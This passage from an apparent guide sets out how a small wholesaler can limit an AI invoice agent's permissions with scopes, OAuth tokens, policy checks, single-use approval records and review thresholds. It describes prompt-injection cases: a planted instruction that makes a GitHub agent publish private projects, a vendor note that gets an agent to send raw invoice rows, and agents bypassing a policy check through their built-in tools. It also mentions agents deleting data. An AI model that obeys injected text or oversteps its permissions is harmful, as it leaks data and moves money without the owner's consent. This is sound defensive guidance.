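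Permissions can also combine across agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) treats one agent as able to influence another if it can write to something the other reads. It treats a direct link between two agents as two-way, because even a reply can carry a hidden instruction. The model also includes the power to approve someone else's access, which a review of each agent's own data access can miss. The paper presents a mathematical model with an illustrative example, so it cannot show how often such combinations cause harm.

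Suppose the wholesaler adds a second agent that keeps supplier records up to date, including bank details. This agent cannot pay anyone, and the invoice agent cannot edit bank details. But if a fraudulent email leads the records agent to change an account number, the invoice agent may pay the thief. To find such links, the wholesaler can list what data each agent can change and which other agents rely on that data.

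Information can combine in the same way. Surapani and colleagues point out that an assistant with access to a person's calendar, location, email and contacts may infer relationships that none of those sources reveals alone. They found several proposed remedies but none that is settled.

MSD says it keeps each vendor's agents inside that vendor's own software by default, to limit combinations among the products it buys. Vendors test their agents there, but may not have tested them thoroughly across other companies' systems. A small company can adopt the same default where its products allow. For example, the assistant in its accounting package would have no access to the company mailbox until someone could explain why the assistant needed it.

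### The wholesaler's permission table

The table below lists permissions for an invoice agent that pays small invoices itself and prepares larger payments for a person to release. All figures are illustrative. A known supplier is one whose bank details a person has already checked and entered.

| Area | The agent may | The agent may not |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Read the invoice folder | Read other folders, or send or delete email |
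| Purchase orders | Read open orders | Change or create orders |
| Supplier records | Check that a supplier is known | See or edit bank details, or add a supplier |
| Payments up to $400 | Pay a known supplier for an invoice that matches an order, up to $5,000 a day in total | Pay anyone else, or split a larger invoice into small payments |
| Payments above $400 | Prepare the payment | Release it |
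| Other agents | Pass on the supplier number, order number and amount | Pass on its access token or the text of an invoice |
| Expiry | Use these permissions for three months | Renew or widen them itself |

The accounting application or the bank has to enforce the payment limits. The wholesaler's 480 small invoices total $96,000 a month, or about $4,600 per day over 21 working days. The daily cap is close to that amount, so on a busy day some payments will wait until the next day or go to the bookkeeper. A higher cap would avoid the delay but increase the possible loss.

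This agent has all three of Meta's properties, since it reads email from strangers, sees confidential prices and makes payments. For payments up to $400, the wholesaler relies on fixed rules instead of a person's approval. Ordinary software checks the invoice against an open order, and the money can go only to the bank account already on file. Whether Meta would accept this as a reliable check depends on how well the software matches invoices to orders. To follow the agencies' advice, the wholesaler would stop the agent from paying small invoices and have it prepare all 600 payments for a person to release.

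OpenAI suggests identifying the most serious result an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. The wholesaler could consider a weekend in which the agent starts making wrong payments early on Saturday, the matching check also fails, and nobody notices until Monday.

| | Most it can pay in a day | Worst loss over two days |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with its own permissions | $5,000 | $10,000 |
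| Agent using the bookkeeper's account | $100,000 | $200,000 |

Who receives the money also matters. With its own permissions, the agent can pay only known suppliers, so the wholesaler could ask them to return the money or deduct it from the next bill. If the agent uses the bookkeeper's account instead, and that account can add new payees, the $200,000 could go to a thief.

The daily cap does not limit the total loss if nobody is checking, and the agent could pay out $150,000 over 30 days. The cap also does not protect information. The agent can read every open order, so a leak could expose the wholesaler's purchase prices even if no money left the account.

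## How does software enforce those limits?

The wholesaler's permission table protects the company only if software blocks requests that violate it. The accounting application, the server that issues access tokens, or a separate check between the model and its tools can do this, but the agent's instructions cannot.

### Why an instruction is weaker than a refusal

A standing instruction such as "never pay more than $400" makes a $5,000 payment less likely but does not rule one out. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that guards access and correctly refuses 99 per cent of unauthorised requests, and points out that an attacker can exploit the remaining 1 per cent. If each malicious email had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, sending 100 would give the attacker a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at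 least once (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). Rewording the failed emails might improve those odds. By contrast, a $400 cap in the accounting application applies the same check to every request, so repeated attempts do not make an over-limit payment more likely to succeed.

Buying a better model is not enough to enforce these limits. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios based on a published study of agent failures. Among the models that completed the test, refusal rates ranged from 38 to 100 per cent. The most expensive model refused only half of the attacks.

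Instructions can also disappear during a long task. When a conversation becomes too long for the model to read at once, the agent's software replaces the older parts with a summary. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which these summaries kept an average of 17 per cent of the user's constraints. It also cites a study of instruction files in which 84 to 96 per cent of the security rules had no matching control in the software.

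### Whose account does the agent use?

An application can enforce an agent's limits only if it can tell the agent apart from everyone else. Enforcement takes two steps, which Surapani and colleagues keep separate. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation decides whether the request is allowed. A valid login completes only authentication. The company has four main login options.

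| Login | What the company can restrict | What the log records | How to revoke access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared staff login | Nothing separately, because the agent can do whatever the employee can | The employee's name, whoever acted | Change the password, which also affects the employee |
| Service account (a login for software) | The account's permissions, which every program using it receives in full | The account, but not which program used it or who asked | Disable it, which stops every program that shares it |
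| Access delegated by a user | The agent gets a chosen part of that user's permissions | The user and, in many applications, the agent's software | Withdraw the user's consent and leave the password alone |
| Separate agent identity | The permissions of that one agent | The agent, plus the person who asked if the software passes on the name | Disable that agent only |

The shared login is the easiest to set up. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people commonly hand their own logins to agents and calls this a bad idea in all contexts. One reason is that if a $5,000 payment goes to the wrong supplier and the bookkeeper denies having prepared it, the wholesaler cannot prove whether the bookkeeper or the agent did. An agent installed on the bookkeeper's computer can create the same problem without anyone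 sharing a password, because it runs under the bookkeeper's account. NIST suggests confining such agents to a sandbox.

An agent that uses a bookkeeper's delegated access can never do more than the bookkeeper can, but it may stop working when the bookkeeper leaves the company. Giving the agent its own identity avoids that problem, but anyone who can instruct the agent may then be able to use permissions they don't have themselves, a risk known as the confused deputy problem. NIST wants to combine the two approaches by giving each agent its own identifier and permissions and also linking it to the person or system that operates it.

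Microsoft adds that teams often fail to decide whose authority the agent is using. When something goes wrong, the logs may contain every tool call but not who authorised it. Microsoft recommends keeping an agent's identity stable and making any extra permissions temporary, instead of creating a new identity for each task. Microsoft sells identity software, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but it agrees with NIST that an agent needs a dedicated identity. The wholesaler could give the invoice agent its own identity and include the bookkeeper's name in each request.

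### Delegated access with OAuth

OAuth is the common standard for access tokens. It lets a person give software limited access to an application without revealing a password. At the wholesaler it would work like this:

1. Request: The agent's software sends the bookkeeper's browser to the accounting application's sign-in page, along with a list of the scopes it wants. A scope is a named permission, such as "read orders" or "prepare payments".

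2. Consent: The bookkeeper signs in on that page, so the agent's software never sees the password. The page lists the scopes, and the bookkeeper accepts or refuses. The Vercel breach began at a screen of this kind, where an employee chose "Allow All".

3. Token: The application returns a short-lived code, which the agent's software exchanges for an access token.

4. Use: The software attaches the token to every request. The application checks that the token is genuine, still in date and broad enough for the action, and refuses the request otherwise.

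5. Expiry: Access tokens often last an hour or less. However, the software usually also holds a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the bookkeeper again. Access can therefore continue for months even though each access token is short-lived. To end the invoice agent's permissions after three months, the wholesaler has to put an end date on the refresh token or withdraw the consent.

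6. Revocation: The bookkeeper or an administrator withdraws the consent, and the refresh token stops working. Some applications rely on what is written in the access token and do not check back with the server that issued it. In those applications, the last access token may keep working until it expires.

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use, so the thieves who took Drift's tokens could query Salesforce directly. NIST points to a newer method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), in which the software must also prove that it holds a private key. A stolen token cannot then be used without the key, though a thief who has taken over the software and its key can still use it.

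Many companies instead connect agents with an API key, a fixed string that works like a password for software. NIST warns that these keys usually give broad access, often last a long time and are often left unprotected in settings files and logs. The PocketOS agent found its credential in such a file.

### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol uses OAuth as its main method of authorising agents and follows the draft of OAuth 2.1, according to the NCCoE.

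When a connector runs on a remote server, the agent's software first contacts it without a token. The connector rejects the request and indicates where to get one. The software then completes the OAuth steps, specifying which connector the token is for. The resulting token is valid only for that connector, which must reject tokens issued for anything else. If the connector needs data from the accounting application, it must get a separate token and may not forward the one it received. Otherwise, the accounting application could not reliably identify the program making the request, and a token meant for a harmless connector might give access to the accounts.

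Authorisation is optional in the protocol. A connector that runs on an employee's computer normally takes its credentials from the computer's settings, and these may be the long-lived keys that NIST warns about. The protocol also lets a connector ask the user for more information during a task. NIST notes that a connector could misuse this feature to request a password, although the protocol's guidance warns against such requests.

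These rules control access to the connector. Whether the agent may make a particular $5,000 payment depends on how precise the scopes are and on any further checks.

### Where coarse scopes fall short

The GitHub assistant needed two read-only tools but got about 40, including 16 that could write. Its classic access token had a single broad scope. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack that exploited this kind of excessive access. Someone planted an instruction in a public project, and it led an agent to read and publish its user's private projects.

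A fine-grained token that allowed only read access to one project would have prevented the attack. But the user's next task might be repairing a program, which requires write access, and the task after that might involve another project. People who have to issue a new token for each task have a good reason to choose a broad one instead.

Accounting software can have the same defect, since a scope called "payments" may not specify the amount or the supplier. NIST cautions that moving to modern standards does not automatically solve this, and it lists two extensions that could help. Rich Authorization Requests let software make a more specific request than a scope allows, such as one payment of $200 to one supplier. Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the limits when one agent calls another, so that permissions shrink as they pass down the chain. The wholesaler benefits only if its accounting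 application supports these extensions.

Parkinson and colleagues propose making permissions elastic. An agent would start with very few and lease more for short periods, with each lease using part of a limited budget. More powerful permissions would use more of it, and they suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Leases would also use more of the budget as the session got closer to a forbidden combination of properties, such as the three in Meta's Agents Rule of Two. The multiplier is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of those properties that the session already has. It is 1.5 when the session has one of the three and 3 when it has two. The software refuses the third regardless of how much budget is left.

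The agent would see these prices when choosing what to do, and separate software would enforce the budget. This addresses the GitHub problem because the assistant could lease write access for the repair and give it back afterwards. But the idea is untested, and a model has no inherent reason to save its budget.

### A check between the model and the tool

A policy check examines each tool call after the model has requested it and before the connected application carries it out. Ordinary software compares the request with written rules and then allows it, refuses it or holds it for a person. For the wholesaler's payment tool, the rule could read:

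```
Pay now only if all of these are true:
  - the request comes from the invoice agent
  - the supplier is on the known-supplier list
  - the order is open, unpaid and for exactly this amount
  - the amount is $400 or less
  - today's payments, including this one, total $5,000 or less

If only a dollar limit fails, save a draft for the bookkeeper.
In every other case, refuse and tell the bookkeeper.
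```

A matching $200 invoice passes, while a matching one for $5,000 becomes a draft. An attempt to pay a $1,000 order in three parts fails because no part equals the full amount. The rule would also stop some legitimate payments. If a supplier adds $12 for delivery to a $200 order, the amounts no longer match and the bookkeeper has to resolve the difference.

The check has to look up the supplier and the order itself rather than rely on the agent's report, because a hidden instruction in the invoice could make the agent report a match that does not exist. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) tested a system that hides a risky tool, such as one that sends email or transfers money, until the task needs it and a trusted step has recorded the required authorisation. In their main simulated benchmark, the system eliminated the risky calls that injected text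 was meant to cause. Tests with seven models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-OSS 120B and Amazon's Nova Premier, showed the same pattern. The protection collapsed when the injected text could forge the authorisation, so an email claiming the bookkeeper's approval must never count as approval.

Agent software may not include such a check. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three frameworks for building agents. All three could control which tools an agent had, but by default none checked the values in each call, such as the amount of a payment.

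The agent must also have no way around the check. Kodathala put his check on a separate machine that the agent had no credentials for, and connected the check to two agent programs. When those programs kept their own built-in tools for files, commands and web access, the model used those tools and never called the check. The company has to switch off such tools or keep the credentials where only the check can use them. Microsoft also recommends that each connected application verify permissions again on every call. If the accounting application or the bank also enforces the $400 limit, a mistake in the policy check will not necessarily lead to a large payment.

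Rules are hard to write for an agent that works through a screen and mouse, because the software registers a click at a certain position, not a payment. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that addresses this by checking the web requests that the clicks produce. The wholesaler could more easily apply the rule to a connector with a clearly named payment tool.

CaMeL moves the check earlier. The model first writes a short program for the whole task, so other software can examine where the data would go and, for instance, make sure that text from an invoice never determines who gets paid. This works only if it is clear what each tool does, so it suits "create payment" better than "click here".

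### One approval for one action

When a person has to approve an action, the software should tie that approval to the exact action the person saw by recording the tool, every input and the approver's name. The approval works only once. If the agent later requests a different amount or supplier, the request fails because it doesn't match what was approved.

The software must be able to tell whether two requests are for the same action. It must treat payments of "$200" and "$200.00" for the same invoice as one action. The record also has to include the invoice number, so that the software doesn't mistake two separate $200 invoices from one supplier for duplicates.

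A common way to enforce single use is to issue a token that works only once, but retries can defeat this even without an attacker. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who approves one $500 transfer. The first token works and the money leaves the account, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent treats the transfer as failed and asks again. If the system records only that the first token is spent, it may issue a second token for the same approval, and another $500 leaves the account.

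They ran agents from three model families through 282 high-risk actions, with four kinds of unclear outcome and three repetitions, for 10,152 runs in all. The agents frequently repeated calls that had the same effect. The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose is a lasting record of the approval itself:

1. When the user approves, the system creates one record of the action, the approval and how many times the action may happen. A repeated request returns the same record instead of creating another.

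2. Before the transfer, the system marks the record as in progress, in a single operation that only one copy of the agent can complete.

3. The system sends the transfer with a fixed reference number, known as an idempotency key. If the same number arrives twice, the payment service returns the first result and moves no more money.

4. When the payment service confirms that number, the system marks the approval as used. If the system crashes before then, it picks up the same record and sends the same number again.

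A second version of the system kept the record on a server and gave the agent only a pointer to it. This version prevented duplicates equally well, so the protection depends on the record rather than the form of the token. The payment service must also use the reference number. If it ignores the number, the record can limit how many approved attempts begin but cannot guarantee that only one payment results, so somebody would have to check the bank account before trying again.

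Shah and Kathrotia stress that the record must be kept outside the agent's conversation, because agent software can summarise or rewind a conversation and lose track of what has already happened. The wholesaler needs the same protection for small invoices that no one has to approve. If a $200 payment goes through but the accounting application has not yet marked the order as paid, a second attempt by the agent would pass the policy check.

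### What tests of these checks found

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, which labels every agent, tool and database with security attributes. SEAgent tracks how information moves among them and applies fixed rules to block an action, allow it or ask the user. Kodathala's check verifies who sent the latest message, then applies rules to the tool and its inputs. Both studies used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attack text in the data an agent reads during simulated office tasks.

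| | Kodathala's check, July 2026 | SEAgent by Ji and colleagues, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Stopped all 7 harmful calls the agents attempted in banking tasks | Stopped all attacks in the benchmarks |
| Legitimate work | Lost 1 payment to a first-time recipient | Completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent, with few false alarms in most scenarios |
| Delay | At most 0.03 milliseconds per decision | About the same running time as without it, in tests with several agents |

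On the same banking tasks, a simpler defence that marks outside text as untrusted let two attacks through. Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with IsolateGPT, which keeps tools apart and relies on language models to plan the work. IsolateGPT's task success fell by up to 34 per cent, and it wrongly flagged up to 20 per cent of cases in multi-tool tasks. Strict separation can therefore prevent a good deal of useful work, while well-chosen rules may interfere with it only slightly.

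Someone still has to write those rules. *Progent*, another policy check, has a language model draft rules for each task and update them as the task goes on. Ordinary software then applies them, and any change that would widen the agent's permissions requires approval. In the tests *Progent* (2025) describes, OpenAI's GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the rules. Having a model draft the rules means a small company doesn't have to write a policy for every job, but it brings back some of the uncertainty that fixed rules were supposed to remove. Christodorescu and colleagues note that people often describe tasks too vaguely for software to work out exactly which permissions the tasks need.

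These results are weak evidence of how often such a check would fail in a real office, because Kodathala and Ji and colleagues each tested their own system, and seven attempted calls is a small number. Ji and colleagues also assume that an agent oversteps only when hostile text prompts it to. That leaves out mistakes such as the deleted Replit database, or a $390 payment to the wrong supplier on the approved list.

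Kodathala acknowledges two gaps that matter to the wholesaler. His check cannot stop a series of permitted calls that together cause harm, and verifying the user's identity doesn't help when hidden text takes effect during that user's own task. Every malicious invoice would reach the agent while it was working for the bookkeeper, so protection would depend on the supplier list and the payment limits.

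A benchmark counts a wrongly refused payment as one lost task, but in an office somebody has to deal with it. If the wholesaler's rule wrongly stopped 5 per cent of its 480 small invoices (an illustrative rate), the bookkeeper would have 24 extra cases a month and might well ask for a looser rule. According to Microsoft, teams usually grant a broad role to get a trial working and never narrow it. A test with fixed rules cannot measure whether an office later loosens its rules or leaves them too broad.

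### Where the standards stand

NIST's NCCoE took comments on its concept paper from 5 February to 2 April 2026. It wants to build working examples from commercial products and publish a practice guide. Besides OAuth and the Model Context Protocol, it is considering OpenID Connect, which confirms who has signed in, and SPIFFE, which gives running software its own verifiable identity. The first phase would cover agents inside organisations, not unknown agents from outside. The suggested uses are everyday staff work, security and software development. The NCCoE also asks how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict its actions, which remains an open question.

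The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a NIST talk scheduled for 10 November. By mid-November, the NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. (The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".) The NCCoE was still inviting comments on a rolling basis and still called the project "potential".

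NIST's August post, a discussion by two of its specialists, draws on those comments and sets no requirements. The specialists say companies can already use short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens that work for only one application. Other tools are less mature. The FIDO Alliance, which develops sign-in standards, is in the early stages of work on credentials that would tie a consumer's agent to its user. A specification called AuthZEN gives applications a standard way to consult an outside policy check, which could spare companies from building a separate link for each product.

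The wholesaler can give its agent a separate identity without waiting for the practice guide. It also has to find out whether its accounting package offers separate scopes for preparing and releasing payments. If the package has only a single "payments" scope, the policy check or the bank will have to enforce the distinction.

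## Where should a person have to approve?

A policy check can hold a payment until someone approves it, but the wholesaler still has to choose which payments to hold. Checking all 600 a month at five minutes each would take the bookkeeper 50 hours, and few people would still be reading closely by the end. If nobody checks any, every mistake that gets past the fixed rules costs money.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, should decide when it needs approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an agent should turn to a person if its chance of success looks too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Ordinary software can check the cost and the type of action, but the chance of success is an estimate that may come from the same model whose mistakes the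 person is meant to catch.

Confidence scores can also measure the wrong thing. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) points out that a high score for each piece of text does not mean the system has distinguished debits from credits. The wholesaler can use a low score to add a review, but should never skip a required review because of a high score.

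### Five tests for a review point

The most obvious test for requiring approval is how severe an action's consequences could be. IMDA recommends approval before an agent edits sensitive data or makes a final decision in a field such as healthcare or law. The six agencies also recommend it for system resets and the deletion of critical records. They would quarantine any request to delete logs until a person approves it, which makes sense because the logs may be the only evidence of what the agent did.

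Whether a mistake can be undone depends on both the system having an undo function and someone noticing in time. Kaffes, in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, an article from Columbia University's engineering school, is most worried about mistakes that happen "quietly, quickly, and at scale", and notes that people may take hours or days to discover them. Railway's customers have 48 hours to undo a deletion, so if an agent deletes something on Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday morning, it is too late to undo it.

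Unusual behaviour can justify reviewing an action that would normally go through. IMDA's example is a delivery route twice as long as the median, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests watching for costs that accumulate. The wholesaler might hold a $300 invoice from a supplier that normally bills $60, even though the amount is under the limit. Tencent's coding assistant can ask a developer again if they approved a type of command for fetching documentation and a later command of that type also writes an unexpected file. The non-profit Partnership on AI warns that badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm people with alerts, so these checks need tuning.

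An action's legal effect matters because its price may not show how far it commits the company. A $30 monthly subscription with a three-year minimum term is a $1,080 contract. IMDA includes actions that may trigger liability among those that need approval.

The last test is whether a person can realistically judge the action. The reviewer needs enough expertise, time and information, and the information is often missing. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks for permission to send to the auditor. A reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse, because the auditor is an approved recipient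 and the file name looks normal.

Hossain and colleagues propose an approval screen that quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact file, the recipient, and a one-sentence summary of the combined effect: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and this action would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the records behind that summary. The software takes these facts from its own log of the agent's actions, not from the agent's description of them. In an exploratory test with 80 volunteers, those who saw a conventional prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

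If the company can't give a reviewer this kind of information, it should consider removing the permission. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that checks for outright refusals before applying any other rule. At the wholesaler, the agent's request to edit bank details never reaches a reviewer, so nobody can approve it by accident.

### How Dayos sorted its IT requests

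Dayos, the agent software company that automated its password resets, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent in 45 days and says this saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. It used scores for severity, reversibility and ease of review to set three tiers, which IMDA published as a case study.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
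| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Resolves the ticket | Fortnightly audit of a selection |
| 2: moderate severity, partially reversible | 30% | Updates to the list of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix | A qualified engineer approves before anything runs |
| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releases of live software, changes to security or permissions | Nothing | People do the work |

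In tier 1, the agent proposes a solution and the employee who opened the ticket accepts it or objects. The agent records how it classified the request and how confident it was, and a designated reviewer audits these records. In tier 2, the agent checks logs, queries the connected systems and writes a summary for the engineer. Dayos says it may let the agent do some tier 3 work once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection are proven.

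The division is sensible, but the boundary between the tiers is unclear. Access requests are in tier 1 and permission changes are in tier 3, although granting access normally changes someone's permissions. Because the audit is fortnightly, an employee who receives access by mistake could copy files for up to two weeks before anyone reviews the decision, and withdrawing the access would not delete the copies. The employee's own confirmation is no protection, since someone who asked for access is unlikely to object to getting it.

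Dayos supplied this account itself and does not report how many tier 1 tickets the agent got wrong, how many of those the audits found, or how often engineers rejected a tier 2 proposal. The company also uses the case to sell its product. Dayos (2026) repeated the three tiers in a press release that offers the software for $60,000 a year. In a June release about its product Athena, Dayos (2026) says the agent resolves "60% of Tier 1 tickets", but the case study puts 60 per cent of all tickets in tier 1 and calls that tier fully automated. If the June wording is right, the agent handles only 36 per cent of all tickets alone.

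### Approving a plan, an action, or a sample

Dayos requires approval for one tier and audits another afterward. A company can also review the agent's plan before it starts, or delay an action so that someone has time to cancel it.

Approving a plan suits tasks with many linked steps, where a poor method at the start would spoil the rest. IMDA suggests letting the person edit the plan as well as accept or reject it. The payments company Ant International has been trialling a version in which staff read and correct a plain-language description of a workflow before software turns it into code. But a plan cannot cover what the agent will read while carrying it out. In the auditor example, the plan to reconcile the invoices and send the totals was fine, but a vendor's note that the agent opened later caused the trouble. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) therefore separates planning from execution, and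 also lets users approve or change individual actions while the assistant carries out the plan.

Requiring approval for each action makes sense when the actions are few, distinct and hard to reverse, and the review should come immediately before the irreversible step. *Guarded Commits* (2026) observes that many companies handle approvals in a separate system, so the software that runs the workflow cannot require one. The log may also keep the reviewer's answer but not the evidence the reviewer saw. If the wholesaler's bookkeeper approves a $5,000 payment in a chat message, but the accounting application would have accepted the payment without that approval, the wholesaler doesn't really have a review point.

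Some products let the reviewer edit an action as well as approve or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can ask for a simple confirmation or hand control to a person who changes the inputs first. The second option would help a bookkeeper who sees that the supplier is right but the amount is wrong. The same document warns that approving actions one by one is already showing strain as agents do more.

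With a cancellation delay, the software schedules an action, tells someone about it and proceeds unless that person objects. The wholesaler could send the bookkeeper a list of its small payments at three o'clock and hold them until four. This works if mistakes are easy to spot and the delay does little harm. But silence counts as consent, so if the bookkeeper is away for that hour, all the payments go out unchecked.

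Checking a sample afterwards suits frequent, low-value actions. It can reveal a pattern of mistakes, though it cannot stop a particular one. Suppose the wholesaler checks a random 48 of its 480 small payments each month, which takes four hours. If 1 per cent of payments are wrong and the errors are unrelated, the sample has about a 62 per cent chance of containing none of them (0.99^48 ≈ 0.62). If one fault has spoiled 50 of the 480, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of those. Checking 12 a week would find such a fault sooner than checking 48 at the end of the month.

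Combining these forms, the wholesaler could assign its checks as follows.

| Action | Check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order | None beforehand | It moves no money |
| Pay a matching invoice of up to $400 | Sample afterwards, with a same-day delay if the software allows it | Small, frequent and often recoverable |
| Pay more than $400 | Approval of each payment | A mistake costs more than a review |
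| Pay a small invoice that is unusual for the supplier | Approval of each payment | The normal error rate may not apply |
| Work through a backlog of 30 mismatched invoices | Approval of the plan, then the usual payment checks | One wrong assumption could affect all 30 |
| Change a supplier's bank details | The agent may not do it | A mistake could redirect every later payment |

The $400 limit is a kind of advance approval that someone gives once for a whole class of payments. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares such rules with approval of every action and with automated review by a model. Participants wrote four rules before the agent started, and each rule allowed a category of action, blocked it or required approval for it.

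### When a review is worth its cost

The $400 figure comes from a calculation. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, d the chance that a reviewer notices the error, L the company's unrecoverable loss and c the cost of one review.

Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With a review, the company pays c and the reviewer misses some errors, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. The review is the cheaper choice when

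c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c.

According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a review is worthwhile if the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of the review divided by the loss it prevents. If the chance of a fault is 30 per cent, for example, a review is worthwhile when it costs 20 per cent of that loss, but not when it costs 40 per cent. Lonkar derives a longer, equivalent condition for checking financial documents.

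Assume that 1 per cent of the wholesaler's payments are wrong and that the bookkeeper notices 70 per cent of the errors. A five-minute review at $36 an hour costs $3. The threshold is therefore $3 ÷ (0.01 × 0.7), or about $430, which the company rounds down to $400. The table applies the same illustrative figures to a month of invoices.

| | 480 invoices below $400 | 120 invoices above $400 |
|---|---|---|
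| Total value | $96,000 | $600,000 |
| Time to review them all | 40 hours | 10 hours |
| Cost of review | $1,440 | $360 |
| Expected loss prevented | $672 | $4,200 |

Reviewing the large invoices prevents losses of almost 12 times its cost, while reviewing the small ones costs more than twice what it saves. A simpler rule would require a person to approve anything irreversible. IMDA lists payments as irreversible, so under that rule the bookkeeper would have to approve all 600 invoices, including the small ones. The simpler rule doesn't require anyone to estimate p, but the calculation lets the bookkeeper concentrate on the 120 invoices that make up 86 per cent of the money.

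The calculation assumes that the wholesaler loses the whole amount of a wrong payment. That is cautious for known suppliers, who may return the money. If the wholesaler could recover half, the threshold would rise to about $860. However, L should also include the cost of the time someone spends chasing a refund, which could exceed the payment if it was only $50.

### What the calculation leaves out

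The threshold is only as good as the estimates behind it. With the review cost held at $3, it moves as follows.

| Chance a payment is wrong | Reviewer notices 90% | Reviewer notices 70% | Reviewer notices 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $667 | $857 | $1,714 |
| 1% | $333 | $429 | $857 |
| 2% | $167 | $214 | $429 |

Oddly, the right-hand column implies that a company with poor reviewers should review less. The arithmetic is correct, because an ineffective check isn't worth paying for, but the company would usually do better to improve the check.

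The wholesaler can estimate p by having a person check every payment for the first few weeks, but a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. Lonkar gives the standard approximation that after n independent checks with no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Supporting a rate below 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 clean invoices, and a rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 2,995, or five months of the wholesaler's invoices. In practice the wholesaler would need more, because invoices that share one supplier's layout are not independent. An agent that reads the first one correctly will probably read the next 20 correctly too, so those 20 add little evidence about other layouts.

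Errors can be linked in the same way. Suppose a supplier changes its invoice layout and the agent misreads 50 invoices, each leading to a wrong payment of $400. Each payment is below the threshold, so nobody reviews it, and the company loses $20,000. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the whole batch is wrong, a $3 check of one invoice has an expected benefit of $140 (0.01 × 0.7 × $20,000), provided the reviewer who finds the error stops the other payments.

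This is why the permission table has a daily cap of $5,000. Under the cap, the agent can make 12 payments of $400 in a day, for a total of $4,800, and the rest have to wait. The cap only gives people more time to check the payments, because the agent would still finish all 50 on the fifth day if nobody did.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for how much to review when unreviewed mistakes cause further mistakes. If errors do not spread, the cheapest policy for actions with the same expected harm is to review all of them when that harm exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. If errors do spread, the harm per action grows with the share left unreviewed, so reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when the harm before any spread is below the cost of a review. In the worked example, that harm is a third of the review cost, and the best policy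 is to review about a fifth of the actions. The wholesaler could not easily measure how fast its errors spread, so the example supports checking a sample but does not show how large the sample should be.

A review may cost more than the reviewer's pay, because other work has to wait. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds this waiting cost to the decision, which raises the threshold. If each five-minute check delayed other work at a cost of $2, the wholesaler's threshold would rise from about $430 to about $710. A company should be careful with this adjustment, since it leads to fewer checks when everyone is busiest. Hiring help or slowing the agent down may be better.

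The 1 per cent average is based on ordinary invoices, so it doesn't account for fraud. A fraudster who learns of the $400 limit can send an invoice for $390. No reviewer will see it, so the wholesaler relies on the matching order and the bank details on file to stop the payment. An average also gives one loss of $200,000 the same weight as 1,000 losses of $200, although the single loss could put a 40-person company out of business. The company should require approval wherever a loss that large is possible, even if p seems tiny.

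Finally, the calculation counts only the company's losses. If the wholesaler used an agent to screen job applicants, wrongly rejecting one might cost the company almost nothing. L would then be close to zero and review would never be worth its cost, even though the applicant loses the chance of a job. The recruitment software company X0PA, another of IMDA's case studies, says it keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection because recruitment has a high impact on those involved. Decisions that affect someone's rights need human review whatever the threshold, and in some cases the law requires it.

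### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive job so that no one person or program can complete it alone. At the wholesaler, the office manager changes suppliers' bank details and the bookkeeper releases payments. Suppose an email arrives in a supplier's name with a new account number. If the bookkeeper did both jobs, one moment of inattention could send the next payment to a thief. With the jobs divided, the office manager phones the supplier on a number already on file before changing the details, and the bookkeeper sees a warning that the account has changed since the last payment.

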